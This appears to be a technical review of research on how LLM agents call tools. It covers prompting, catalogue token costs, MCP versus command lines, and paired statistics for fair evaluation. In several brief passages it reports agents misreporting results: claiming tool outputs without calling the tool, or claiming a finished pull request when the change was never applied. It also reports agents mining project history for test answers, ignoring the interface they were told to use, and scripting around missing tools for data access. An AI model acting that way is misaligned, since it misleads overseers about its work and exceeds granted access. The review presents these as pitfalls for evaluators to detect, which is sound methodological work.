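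Changing the prompt is easier, and its effect depends on both position and wording. With Paipuru's original prompt, the agent called CodeCompass in 30 of 35 trials on hidden files. With a mandatory checklist at the end of the prompt, it called the tool in 31 of 31, and the score rose from 96.6 to 99.4 percent. Paipuru put the checklist at the end because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. But the checklist changed the format and the position together, and a difference of five missed calls could be chance (*p* ≈ 0.055 by Fisher's exact test). Paipuru reports the improvement only for hidden files, so the checklist may not help on the import-chain tasks, where the agent never used the tool.

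Paturi and colleagues added a short instruction that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer. On questions that did not need the available tool, Llama 3.3 70B's share of correct answers rose from 38 to 84 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 66 to 93 percent. But on questions that did need the tool, the share of trials in which GPT-OSS 20B called it fell from 94 to 72 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct answers fell from 95 to 87 percent. Anyone who adds such an instruction should therefore test it on both kinds of question.

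Prompts do less to stop a model from trusting bad results. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. The table shows how often the models repeated planted errors and how accurate they were when the search results were correct.

| Instruction | Search errors repeated | Code errors repeated | Accuracy with correct search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
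| Compare results with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify conflicting results with more calls | 70.0% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

Asking for verification is the safest choice here because it did not reduce accuracy, but models still repeated most of the search errors. Marking results as low-reliability had a similar effect, reducing the share of search errors that models repeated from 75.4 to 70.3 percent. A server can do this only if it can identify which of its data are doubtful. Sun and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging agents to acknowledge uncertainty often increased warnings but lowered accuracy.

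After a failed call, the model can write a short diagnosis before trying again. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, call this structured reflection. They introduced errors, such as a wrong tool or a bad argument, into correct sequences of calls. They then trained small models on about 5,000 examples, each containing the failed call, a diagnosis and the corrected call, and tested them on about 1,000 other failures.

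| Llama 3.1 8B | Repaired on the first try | Repaired within five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Prompt asking for reflection | 1.5% | 12.6% |
| Training on worked examples | 3.2% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 26.4% |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good attempts, helped most, but the trained model still failed to repair 95 percent of calls on the first try. On a separate test of conversations with several tool calls, accuracy rose from 5.1 to 7.1 percent for this model and from 16.3 to 20.8 percent for Qwen3 4B. Su and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the training and test failures came from the same set of planted errors. The results show that small models can learn to recover from familiar errors, but they provide little evidence about large models or unfamiliar failures.

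Training can also target the other errors. *Making Every Tool Call Count* reduced repeated calls from 13.5 to 1.0 percent by adjusting the rewards during training. In *From Proof to Program*, telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints improved its reasoning, according to the judge, but lowered its accuracy from 27.0 to 25.1 percent. Training it on pairs of better and worse solutions improved the reasoning more, with accuracy at 27.6 percent, although the trained model scored lower on an automatic check of individual steps.

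Excessive trust in tools has been harder to train away. Yang and colleagues' most successful method, which also used pairs of better and worse responses, reduced the rate of repeated search errors by 1 to 5 percentage points. When they instead trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples, some of which showed how to resist wrong results, its rate of repeated errors rose from 68.8 to 78.6 percent, and it became less accurate when the results were correct.

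Models' internal states contain some of the information needed to make better decisions about when to call a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a simple classifier on these states to predict whether a question needed a tool. More than 90 percent of the time, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen question that needed a tool above a randomly chosen one that did not. Wu and colleagues found that similar classifiers usually predicted need more accurately than the models' own reports, but could not reliably predict whether a call would improve the answer. These classifiers require access to the model's internal states, which developers have for open models but not for models available only through a company's interface.

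## Choosing the interface and limiting its cost

Every tool in a model's catalogue uses tokens, whether or not the model calls it. This hardly matters for one or two tools, but a few dozen can use more tokens than the task itself. Developers can reduce the number of tokens used by changing how the model finds and calls its tools.

### What a catalogue costs

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. At every exchange (one request to the model and its reply), the scaffolding sends the whole conversation again, along with the tool catalogue. A catalogue of 10,000 tokens over 20 exchanges therefore adds:

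10,000 × 20 = 200,000 input tokens

Tool results build up in the same way. If the fifth exchange leads to a 2,000-token result, the scaffolding sends it in each of the next 15 exchanges, which adds another 30,000 tokens.

Many catalogues are larger than this. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, which would add 1.1 million tokens over 20 exchanges.

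Model providers reduce the bill through caching: when a request begins with the same text as a recent one, they charge less for the repeated part. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, use a discount of 90 percent, close to what the hosted providers in their study charge. At that rate, the first copy of the 10,000-token catalogue costs full price and the other 19 cost a tenth:

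10,000 + 0.1 × 190,000 = 29,000 full-price tokens

Caching makes the catalogue cheaper, but it still fills 10,000 tokens of the context window at every exchange, and the model still has to choose among all its tools. The discount applies only to unchanged text, so adding a tool halfway through a conversation can remove it. The protocol's own caching hints are separate and save no tokens.

### Whether large catalogues lead to worse choices

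Small models choose worse from long lists. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three of them on 500 queries each, with catalogues of 10, 50 and 100 tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right tool 98.4 percent of the time from 10 tools and 88.2 percent from 100, and the other two models' accuracy fell about as much. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 67.7 to 50.8 percent as irrelevant tools expanded the catalogue from 15 to 120. Trimming the catalogue to 43 tools raised accuracy to 59.8 percent.

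Stronger models may lose less when given a long list of tools. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, gave three open models either 42 tools or a short list, averaging 2.6 tools, that a smaller model had picked for the task. The short list raised the weakest model's success rate from 36 to 56 percent and made no difference to another model. The strongest model did slightly worse with the short list, succeeding 82 percent of the time instead of 86. None of these tests included a leading model of late 2026, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be on those models.

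The range of tasks a server's tools cover can matter more than the number of tools. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested widely used MCP servers for two business platforms, ServiceNow and GitLab. The ServiceNow server had 83 tools and the GitLab server had 81, yet agents completed 12 to 19 percent of the ServiceNow tasks and 45 to 49 percent of the GitLab tasks. The ServiceNow server had no suitable tool for 210 of its 330 tasks. An agent asked to order an iPad found the item but had no tool for ordering it, so it created a support ticket instead.

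### Loading, searching and recommending tools

The main options differ in what the model sees at the start and what it does next.

| Interface | What the model sees at the start | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| All tools loaded | Every schema | Calls a tool directly |
| Search on demand | One tool for searching and one for making calls | Searches, reads the matching schemas, then makes a call |
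| Recommended servers | The schemas of servers chosen for the task | Calls a tool directly |
| Code in a sandbox | One tool for searching and one for running code | Writes a script that calls several tools |
| Command line | One tool that runs commands | Types a command it knows, or reads a program's help text first |

Whether searching saves tokens depends on how many tools the model would otherwise carry. Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, estimate about 700 tokens for a typical schema and 170 for the pair of search tools. At 700 tokens each, a 10,000-token catalogue holds about 14 tools. Suppose a task takes 20 exchanges and needs two of them. Searching adds one exchange, and the two schemas it finds stay in the conversation for the other 20:

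170 × 21 + 1,400 × 20 = 31,570 tokens

That is less than a sixth of the 200,000 tokens needed to load everything. But if the online shop's server offers only "count_orders", loading it uses 700 × 20 = 14,000 tokens, while searching for it uses 17,570, so the shop should just load it.

The extra exchange also takes time and requires resending the rest of the conversation. Based on earlier reports, Schlapbach (2026) says in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* that tool calls increase two to three times.

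A search can also miss the tool that the model needs. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), every method got worse as the library grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tools. For an ordinary similarity search, the F1 score, which falls when a search misses needed tools or returns unneeded ones, dropped from 0.50 with 4,000 tools to 0.42 with 8,000.

One remedy is to narrow the list of tools in two stages. *HGMF* (Xing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first selected groups of servers whose descriptions resembled the request, then groups of tools within those servers, and left the final choice to a language model. The library had 2,797 tools on 308 servers. Accuracy averaged 82.3 percent across eight small models and several library sizes, compared with 78.1 percent for an earlier method. The gains came from large libraries. With only 41 tools, two-stage filtering scored up to 30 points lower than the earlier method on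 some models, so it's a poor choice for a small library.

The scaffolding also needs a fallback for when the search fails. In Rai's main test, the small model that picked the tools left out a necessary one in 3 of 119 tasks. The agent could then search the full catalogue and, if that also failed, request more tools up to twice. An earlier version without this limit made the system 14 times slower with 2,000 tools.

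Server recommendation moves the choice to an earlier point, before the developer connects anything. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, built a dataset of 4,800 software development tasks and 5,642 MCP servers, and a program that recommends servers in three steps:

1. It ranks servers by how well their descriptions match the task and whether they fit its practical constraints, such as the programming language.
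2. It adds similar servers that the ranking may have missed.
3. A language model reorders the resulting list.

The practical constraints matter because a server can match a task and still not run on the developer's system. The program ranked servers better than the existing methods He and colleagues compared it with. Better rankings should save developers some trial and error, but they don't show that a model completes more tasks with the recommended servers.

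### Calling tools from code

All three of these approaches still send every tool result through the model. Code avoids this. Suppose the shop's server has only the two basic tools from earlier, one that lists orders and one that looks up a shipment. With code execution, the model can count October's unshipped orders without reading every record:

1. The model finds the two tools and reads how to call them.
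2. It writes a script that goes through October's orders, looks up each shipment and counts those that have not left.
3. The scaffolding runs the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine.
4. Only the script's output, such as "212", enters the context window. If the script fails, the model reads the error and writes a new version.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, February 2026) compared this method with ordinary tool calls. The study used 10 of the 28 servers in MCP-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that use real MCP servers. The 10 servers covered subjects such as weather, unit conversion, Wikipedia and scientific computing. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each attempted 20 tasks that needed one server, 10 that needed two and 4 that needed three. Three judges based on GPT-4o scored the results.

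Calling tools through code reduced token use for every model and server configuration, and it saved the most tokens on tasks that involved several servers. Many tasks took dozens of turns with ordinary tool calls, while most took one turn with code. Part of that drop comes from how Felendler and colleagues counted turns, because each ordinary tool call was one turn, but so was a script that called ten tools. Average running time also fell, although more of the code runs were unusually slow, mainly because the agent spent a long time searching for tools.

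Code and ordinary calls produced work of about the same quality on tasks with one or two servers. On some three-server tasks, code produced worse work, typically because the script left out a condition the task required. An agent that makes one call at a time can notice such a gap from an intermediate result and adjust, whereas a script has to include the condition from the start. Ordinary calls were also sometimes better for open-ended reading on Wikipedia and Reddit, while code suited arithmetic and unit conversion.

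Felendler and colleagues' code agent also loaded tool descriptions only when it needed them, so they changed two things at once. Rai's November 2026 test helps separate the two effects. Rai registered the analysis in advance and ran 119 tasks on a simulated company with 12 servers and 42 tools. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the average tokens per task in brackets. In the "short list" columns, a smaller model picked the tools.

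| Model | All tools, ordinary calls | Short list, ordinary calls | Search, code | Short list, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 85.7% (26,602) | 82.4% (15,099) | 99.2% (4,362) | 98.3% (5,703) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% (16,779) | 86.6% (10,439) | 89.1% (5,112) | 93.3% (3,921) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% (74,608) | 56.3% (35,547) | 55.5% (7,553) | 67.2% (9,867) |

Code with search used 70 to 90 percent fewer tokens than ordinary calls with all tools loaded. It also clearly raised the success rates of Qwen and Nemotron, while Gemma's small gain could be chance. Comparing the two short-list columns isolates the effect of code, since the same small model picked the tools in both. All three models did better with code, but the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and once Rai accounted for this, only Qwen's improvement was statistically significant. Rai had expected a short list to improve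 on code with search, but the results did not confirm this for any model, even after another 119 tasks.

Rai had added a note to each tool listing the fields it returns, and these notes mattered more for the two weaker models. Without them, success with code fell from 89 to 66 percent for Gemma and from 56 to 16 percent for Nemotron, well below their results with ordinary calls. Qwen's success rate fell by less than two points. A script has to name the fields it reads, so a model that doesn't know them must guess. An output schema, like the one for "count_orders" above, can supply this information.

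Many of Rai's tasks involved chains of lookups or totals over many records, which favor code. *E-Bench* (2026) let models decide when to use code. Access to code sharply reduced the number of MCP calls and often raised the score on tasks where a model always chose it, but made almost no difference on tasks where models never did.

Code is less suitable for actions that need approval. A script can send fifty emails in one run, so the host would have to pause it before each email or ask the manager to approve the whole script. Felendler and colleagues also warn that running code written by a model allows new kinds of attack, and that a sandbox alone does not prevent them all.

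### The August 2026 comparison

A command line avoids the catalogue altogether. Published estimates of how much more MCP costs range from about 3 to 35 times, but each came from different software and a different task. In August 2026, Alier Forment and colleagues therefore ran one fixed task under many conditions. The agent had to do six things in a private repository on GitHub:

1. Find a particular open issue.
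2. Create a branch, which is a separate copy of the code to work on.
3. Apply a supplied change to a file.
4. Commit the change.
5. Open a pull request.
6. Report how many files a certain folder contains.

Alier Forment and colleagues checked the agent's work with a program instead of relying on its own account. After each run, the program looked on GitHub for the branch, the changed file and the pull request, and compared the file count the agent reported with the real one.

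They tested seven scaffoldings and five models, though not every combination. The five scaffoldings that support MCP ran the task with GitHub's official MCP server, which has 44 tools, and separately with only a command line. The other two, pi and Tau, are minimal programs without MCP support. The table shows the median number of input tokens in completed runs.

| Scaffolding | Command line | MCP | MCP divided by command line |
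|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 14,660 | – | – |
| Tau | 16,459 | – | – |
| Codex | 82,378 | 1,325,312 | 16.09 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 70,836 | 0.84 |
| opencode | 137,800 | 130,382 | 0.95 |
| qwen-code | 297,649 | 219,075 | 0.74 |
| Claude Code | 410,797 | 235,892 | 0.57 |

The largest consistent difference is between scaffoldings. With only a command line, the five that support MCP used from 5 times (Codex against Tau) to 28 times (Claude Code against pi) as many tokens as the minimal programs. GitHub's catalogue cannot be the cause, because no MCP server was attached in these runs. Claude Code has 27 tools of its own, and its requests start at about 22,000 tokens, more than pi typically used for the whole task. However, the 28-fold figure is based on only two completed Claude Code runs, and the minimal programs differ from the others in many ways besides their lack of MCP support.

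The last column mixes different models, so the fairest comparison of the two interfaces uses the 13 cases in which the same scaffolding and model completed the task with both. MCP used between 0.43 and 29.06 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Nine of the 13 ratios lie between 0.61 and 1.30. When Alier Forment and colleagues repeated identical runs, the largest run typically used 1.5 times as many tokens as the smallest, so most of these ratios could reflect ordinary variation between runs.

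The other four ratios are 0.43 for Claude Code, 1.79 for opencode, and 2.27 and 29.06 for Codex. The highest comes from one run in which a small Qwen model made 108 tool calls and used 2.4 million tokens. Codex's 16-fold figure in the table is the median of two runs, so this run accounts for most of it. Under Tau, the same model finished the task with 17,416 tokens, about 139 times fewer.

A scaffolding can limit MCP's token use by fetching tool schemas on demand, as Hermes did. Hermes sent the model seven schemas, including two for finding and calling GitHub's tools, while the other four scaffoldings sent all 44 of GitHub's schemas with every request. Its completed MCP runs used a median of 70,836 tokens, against 216,986 for the others. Hermes's other features may account for part of the difference, because it was the only scaffolding that fetched schemas on demand, and it also used far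 fewer tokens than three of the other four when the model had only a command line.

Three of 19 runs failed with each interface, MCP and the command line. When Alier Forment and colleagues repeated the tests that used locally run models, 25 of 29 runs succeeded with each. The failed MCP runs were more expensive, accounting for 12.9 percent of spending on MCP runs ($0.41 at list prices), compared with 2.2 percent ($0.06) for the command line. With so few failures, one run can change these shares a great deal. The MCP share was above 40 percent until Alier Forment and colleagues found that a mistake in their own configuration had caused one of the failures.

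The totals are also equal only when the smallest model is included. Without it, one of 14 command-line runs failed, compared with three of 14 MCP runs. Alier Forment and colleagues chose this split after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence. However, qwen-code running GLM-5.2 failed all four of its attempts with MCP, which is a clear concern.

Agents often did not use the interface they were given. In an earlier experiment where agents could reach GitHub in several ways, only 6 of 21 runs used only the MCP tools. Telling the agents to use MCP made little difference. For the main comparison, Alier Forment and colleagues removed the command line's login details during MCP runs. Even then, only 11 of the 17 MCP runs with recorded calls used MCP tools exclusively, and two never called an MCP tool. A tester who doesn't check the logs may therefore attribute the cost of a command-line run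 to MCP.

The comparison shows that MCP was unnecessary for this task and that the choice of scaffolding can matter far more than the choice of interface. But it covers only one task, on a service with an excellent command-line program, so it cannot show which interface is cheaper in general.

### The dispute over command lines

Supporters of command lines argue that models already know how to use them. Training data includes decades of manuals, tutorials and questions about programs such as git, while tool schemas are recent. A model can also learn an unfamiliar program by reading its help text. By this argument, small models should benefit most from a command line, but the August comparison gives little support for that. The small Qwen model did not complete the task in two combinations, both with a command line, but completed it in the same two scaffoldings with MCP.

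Bechard and colleagues present the strongest results in favor of the command line. They ran 729 tasks on ServiceNow, GitLab and the business management program ERPNext. Agents with ready-made MCP servers completed far fewer tasks than agents that used a command line to send requests straight to each platform. To find out why, the researchers also tried a single general tool that sends any request to the platform without a command line.

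| Interface | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made MCP tools | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Command line | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| One general tool | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

The general tool performed as well as the command line and cost much less. An MCP server could offer such a tool, so the poor results in the first row come from narrow tools, not from the protocol. Missing tools explain only part of the problem. On the 444 tasks that all the interfaces could in principle handle, Sonnet completed 52 percent with the MCP tools and 73 percent with the command line. Many of the MCP tools accepted only a few of the fields that the platform allows.

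A command line has other strengths that these short tasks hardly tested. The agent can save a large result to a file and filter it there, or update dozens of records with one command.

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) compared MCP tools with typed commands that offered the same operations, testing six models in three simulated environments: a household, a shop and a science laboratory. Commands scored higher in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and MCP used fewer tokens in 10 of the 18. Some differences were large, and the better format could change between environments for the same model. Qwen3 14B scored 20 percent with MCP and 57 percent with commands in the household, but 64 percent with MCP and 60 percent with commands in the shop. Because the commands were specific to these environments, the test provides little evidence about the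 benefit of already knowing a program like git. The results suggest that neither format is better in itself, so a developer has to test both with the model and task in question.

Shi and colleagues also found a way to reduce errors with either format. The model first chooses an action, then writes it as a tool call or a command. If the call or command is faulty, the scaffolding prompts the model to correct it without reconsidering the action. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method raised scores in all six settings, by 0.8 to 9.0 points.

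The main argument for MCP is that a command line does not suit every service or organization. Some services have no command-line program. An agent may also not know in advance which services it will need, and MCP lets it discover their tools while it runs. Malik and colleagues at Microsoft add that an MCP server can give each user access to particular tools, keep passwords hidden from the model and record every call in a consistent format. MCP also returns results in a defined structure, whereas a command's printed output can change between versions of a program. Malik and colleagues recommend command lines for a developer's own machine and MCP wherever an agent uses shared or sensitive systems.

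However, their argument compares a command line that has unrestricted access to the machine with a properly configured MCP server. A developer can also run the command line in an isolated container, using an account with few permissions. Bechard and colleagues suggest going further, with a separate program that holds the password, adds it to the agent's requests and logs those requests. Access control through MCP also depends on each server's programmer.

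For the online shop, "count_orders" is still the simpler choice. A command-line database program would let the assistant answer more questions, but with an ordinary staff account the assistant could also change or delete orders, while "count_orders" can only count them. If the manager later wants more varied questions answered, the programmer could give the assistant a read-only database account.

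The account's permissions matter even when the list of tools is short. On 12 ServiceNow tasks in Bechard and colleagues' test, the agent had no MCP tool for the data it needed, so it used another tool to create a script on the platform that fetched the data.

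## Setting up a fair comparison with and without tools

The tool's design, the prompt and the scaffolding all affect a model's score, so a team measuring what one tool contributes must keep everything else the same. The team also needs enough tasks to tell a real gain from chance.

### The procedure

Suppose the online shop's team wants to test its order server. It should work in this order:

1. Fix the model version, scaffolding, prompt, tasks and scoring rule before the first run.
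2. Run every task with and without the tool, changing nothing else.
3. Restore the database, files and conversation to the same starting point before each run.
4. Check the end state, such as the record in the database, instead of trusting the assistant's report.
5. Log which tools the assistant called.
6. Repeat the runs to see how much the results vary.
7. Report accuracy, cost and running time as separate figures.

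Evaluators can easily overlook differences in setup. In late 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that its AI testing center had been giving agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, while other evaluators had not. The center discovered the difference only by reading the other evaluators' transcripts.

The team should also tune the tool on tasks that are not in the test. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did this with a program that decides whether a model should use a tool. They trained it on 250 school mathematics problems and tested it on 250 others.

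A tool often gives the model extra steps and tokens as well as new information. If the team is deciding whether to switch the tool on, the comparison should include these extras, because the team will pay for them. If the budget is fixed, the model should have the same amount to spend with and without the tool. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews many such tests, including one by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from an addition to a web agent could disappear once the plain agent had 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed description of each page.

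Each task needs a new conversation because an earlier tool call can influence the next answer. Paturi and colleagues therefore treat questions that follow a tool call as a separate condition.

Resetting the environment can break the scoring. In their GitHub comparison, Alier Forment and colleagues at first checked whether each pull request referred to a particular issue number. Every reset gave the issue a new number, so no run could pass. A team can catch errors like this by running its checker on a correct solution first.

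One of their runs also shows why the end state matters. The agent opened a pull request, reported the right number of files and exited without an error, but never applied the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in every trial but, according to an independent check, solved the task in only 44 percent of them.

Logs help separate the model's errors from the scaffolding's. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that agents reported tool results without making any call in 0 to 42.5 percent of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was scaffolding that accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, then ended the run without carrying out the request.

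When a fault in the setup makes a task fail, like the credential error that looked like a failure of MCP, the team should fix the fault and rerun the task. The team should check for such faults equally carefully in both conditions, or the reruns will favor one of them.

### All tasks, or only those with a tool call

Comparing all tasks measures the effect of giving the shop's assistant the tool. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes the same approach in trials with people, called intention-to-treat analysis. It counts everyone who had access to a tool, whether or not they used it. The result is usually smaller than the effect per use, because people who didn't use the tool dilute it.

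The assistant chooses when to call the tool, so the tasks where it does may differ from the rest, as they did with CodeCompass. Counting only those tasks can therefore make the comparison unfair. Comparing each of them with its own run without the tool removes the difference in difficulty, but Zhang shows that this can still give the wrong answer.

Suppose a tool is useless. In any run, the assistant has a 50 percent chance of getting stuck, whatever the task. When it gets stuck it calls the tool if it has one, and then answers wrongly. Otherwise it answers correctly without a call. On 100 tasks, the team would typically see this:

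| Tasks counted | Number | Right with the tool available | Right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Tasks with a call | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Tasks without a call | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The first row correctly shows no effect. In the second, the tool appears to ruin 25 answers because the team selected runs that had already gone wrong and compared them with new attempts, half of which went well. If the assistant instead called the tool only when it had nearly finished, a useless tool would appear to help.

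Zhang also cites Cho and Park's test of giving agents written skills, in which the two kinds of comparison gave opposite results. Agents did better on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they didn't. But on the tasks where they retrieved one, they did worse than on the same tasks with skills switched off.

A team that wants results for a particular group of tasks, such as all questions that need order data, should define the group before the runs. It can also estimate the average gain on tasks where the assistant calls the tool by dividing the overall gain by the share of tasks with a call. If the tool raised accuracy by 3 points and the assistant called it on a quarter of the tasks, the gain on those tasks would be 12 points. This assumes that the tool makes no difference unless the assistant calls it. That can be false, as it was when an unneeded tool made Gemini 2.5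 Flash-Lite lose answers even though the model rarely called it.

### A worked example with 200 tasks

The shop's team runs 200 tasks. The assistant gets 150 right alone and 156 with the tool, a gain of 3 percentage points.

| | Right with the tool | Wrong with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 138 | 12 | 150 |
| Wrong alone | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard one for paired results like these, uses only the 30 tasks whose outcome changed. If the tool made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. The chance of 18 or more heads in 30 tosses is about 0.181. A two-sided test also counts the equally uneven result in the other direction:

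*p* = 2 × 0.181 ≈ 0.36

If the tool had no effect, a split at least this uneven would therefore occur about 36 percent of the time. That figure is not the probability that the tool has no effect. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from −2.4 to +8.4 points, so the tool might lower the shop's accuracy slightly or raise it by a useful amount. The team has shown neither that the tool improves accuracy nor that it makes no difference.

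The same net gain can be stronger evidence when fewer answers change. If the tool had fixed six answers and broken none, *p* would be about 0.03. With 30 changed answers, the split would have to be at least 21 to 9 for *p* to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. The Python library *evalci* (2026), for example, runs the test and gives a confidence interval.

To plan a larger test, the team can use a formula from Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. Let *g* be the gain it wants to detect and *d* the share of tasks whose outcome changes. The number of tasks needed is:

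*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. With *g* = 0.03 and *d* = 0.15, as in the example:

*n* = 7.84 × 0.1491 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,300 tasks

If only 5 percent of outcomes changed, about 430 tasks would be enough. With 200 tasks and 15 percent changing, the team could reliably detect only gains of about 7.5 points or more. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests calculating the smallest detectable effect in advance to decide whether a test is worth running.

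Many power calculators assume two separate sets of tasks, so adapting their output to paired data is risky. In Kotawala's example, the comparison needs 1,028 tasks, but applying a common shortcut to the output of three popular tools gives 515.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Fifty versions of one question about late orders provide less evidence than fifty different questions, and running 200 tasks five times does not provide as much evidence as running 1,000 different tasks. The team should average the repeats for each task and compare those averages. McNemar's test needs a single right or wrong result for each task in each condition, so comparing averages requires another paired test, such as the sign-flip test in *evalci*.

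### Percentages and percentage points

An advertisement could describe the shop's result as a rise in accuracy of 3 percentage points, from 75 to 78 percent; a 4 percent rise in the number of tasks done correctly, from 150 to 156; or a 12 percent fall in errors, from 50 to 44. All three are correct, but only the first directly shows how many more tasks in a hundred the assistant gets right.

Supermodel, a company that tested its own code-analysis MCP server, gives enough detail to convert between relative and percentage-point changes. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 249 of 500 software tasks without the server and 212 with it. The company reports this as a relative change of −14.9 percent, which is a loss of 7.4 percentage points. The model solved 18 tasks only with the server and 55 only without it. McNemar's test gives a *p* below 0.0001, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

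The same test shows why cost should be reported separately. With the server, the cost per task fell from $0.48 to $0.41, but the agent solved fewer tasks, so the cost per solved task stayed at $0.97. Each run took about 12 percent longer.

### Leaked answers

A model with web search may find the test's answers online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this on medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

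A high leak rate can have little effect on the score. Gemini answered 97 percent of those questions correctly without search and 99 percent with it, so leaks could have added little. On MedMCQA, another medical exam set, search raised the score of an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch from 72 to 87 percent. The agent found answer pages for about a quarter of the questions, so leaks could explain a large part of that gain.

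Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4 percent, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The estimate is uncertain because it compares questions with and without leaks and assumes both groups are equally difficult. The researchers detected the answer itself in the search results for only 3 of the 149 questions, so these leaked answers could add about 2 points at most.

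Leaks can also come from files. According to NIST, coding agents have searched a project's history and found later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. Its testing center now runs coding tests fully offline and suggests removing project histories and other files that reveal solutions. A team testing web search can't go offline, but it can block sites that host the test, save every page the model opens, or write new questions. The shop's private order questions carry little risk of a leak as long as the reference answers are not in the database.

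### Model judges

Teams often use another language model to score answers. When a program can check the end state of the task instead, it is usually more accurate. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a test of agents that operate desktop software, such a program agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge agreed on 95.

Poor reference answers make judging much worse. The benchmark that Gurram examined had reference answers such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task without giving the temperature. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4 percent under a simple text-matching rule and 5.6 percent under a program that checked the tool calls, their arguments, the final state and the reported values.

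The scoring method can also hide an effect. Gurram replaced one argument in the first tool call with a wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London, and compared each run with a normal run of the same task. The error rate rose by 22 percentage points when a program scored the runs, but by only 2.5 points when a panel of three model judges did. The references that misled the judges also misled people. In 18 cases where the program disagreed with the majority of three human reviewers, the recorded data supported the program in 16 and the reviewers in none.

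*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of tool-call sequences. On hard requests without a reference answer, all six reached only 77 to 82 percent agreement with a rule-based scorer. That scorer compares the names of arguments but not their values, so the test does not measure whether a judge would notice the wrong month in a query. Supplying the reference answer usually raised agreement but lowered it for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

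Overall agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. In an example from Jarmak, two graders agree on 90 of 100 answers. They both pass 85 and both fail 5, and each fails 5 that the other passes. If one is a human and the other a model, the model has missed half of the answers that the human failed. A team should therefore check its judge on a sample that includes plenty of wrong answers. It should also keep the judge from knowing which answers came from the tool. A majority vote helps somewhat, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that each additional vote helps less.

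### When added text only reshuffles the answers

Any tool adds text to the context window, and even meaningless text can change answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of random letters in front of test questions and tried each question 20 times with the letters and 20 times without. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than one point on each of four datasets. But on the 10% of factual questions where its accuracy fell most, the drop was 11 points larger than chance would explain.

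In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (October 2026), Yu, Heyman and colleagues examined whether gains from added text could come from such changes. They inserted one of five kinds of text after a sentence in each question: blank space, a copy of the sentence, a paraphrase, an explanation by the same model, or an explanation by a stronger model. They tested seven open models on two sets of exam questions and one set of claims to fact-check.

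Their sign-randomization test works as follows:

1. For each question, calculate the model's margin, which is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the best wrong option. A positive margin means a correct answer.
2. Insert the text and measure how far the margin moves.
3. Keep the size of each movement but choose its direction by a coin toss, then count how many answers this would fix and break.
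4. Repeat the coin tosses 1,000 times to find the range of results that random directions produce.

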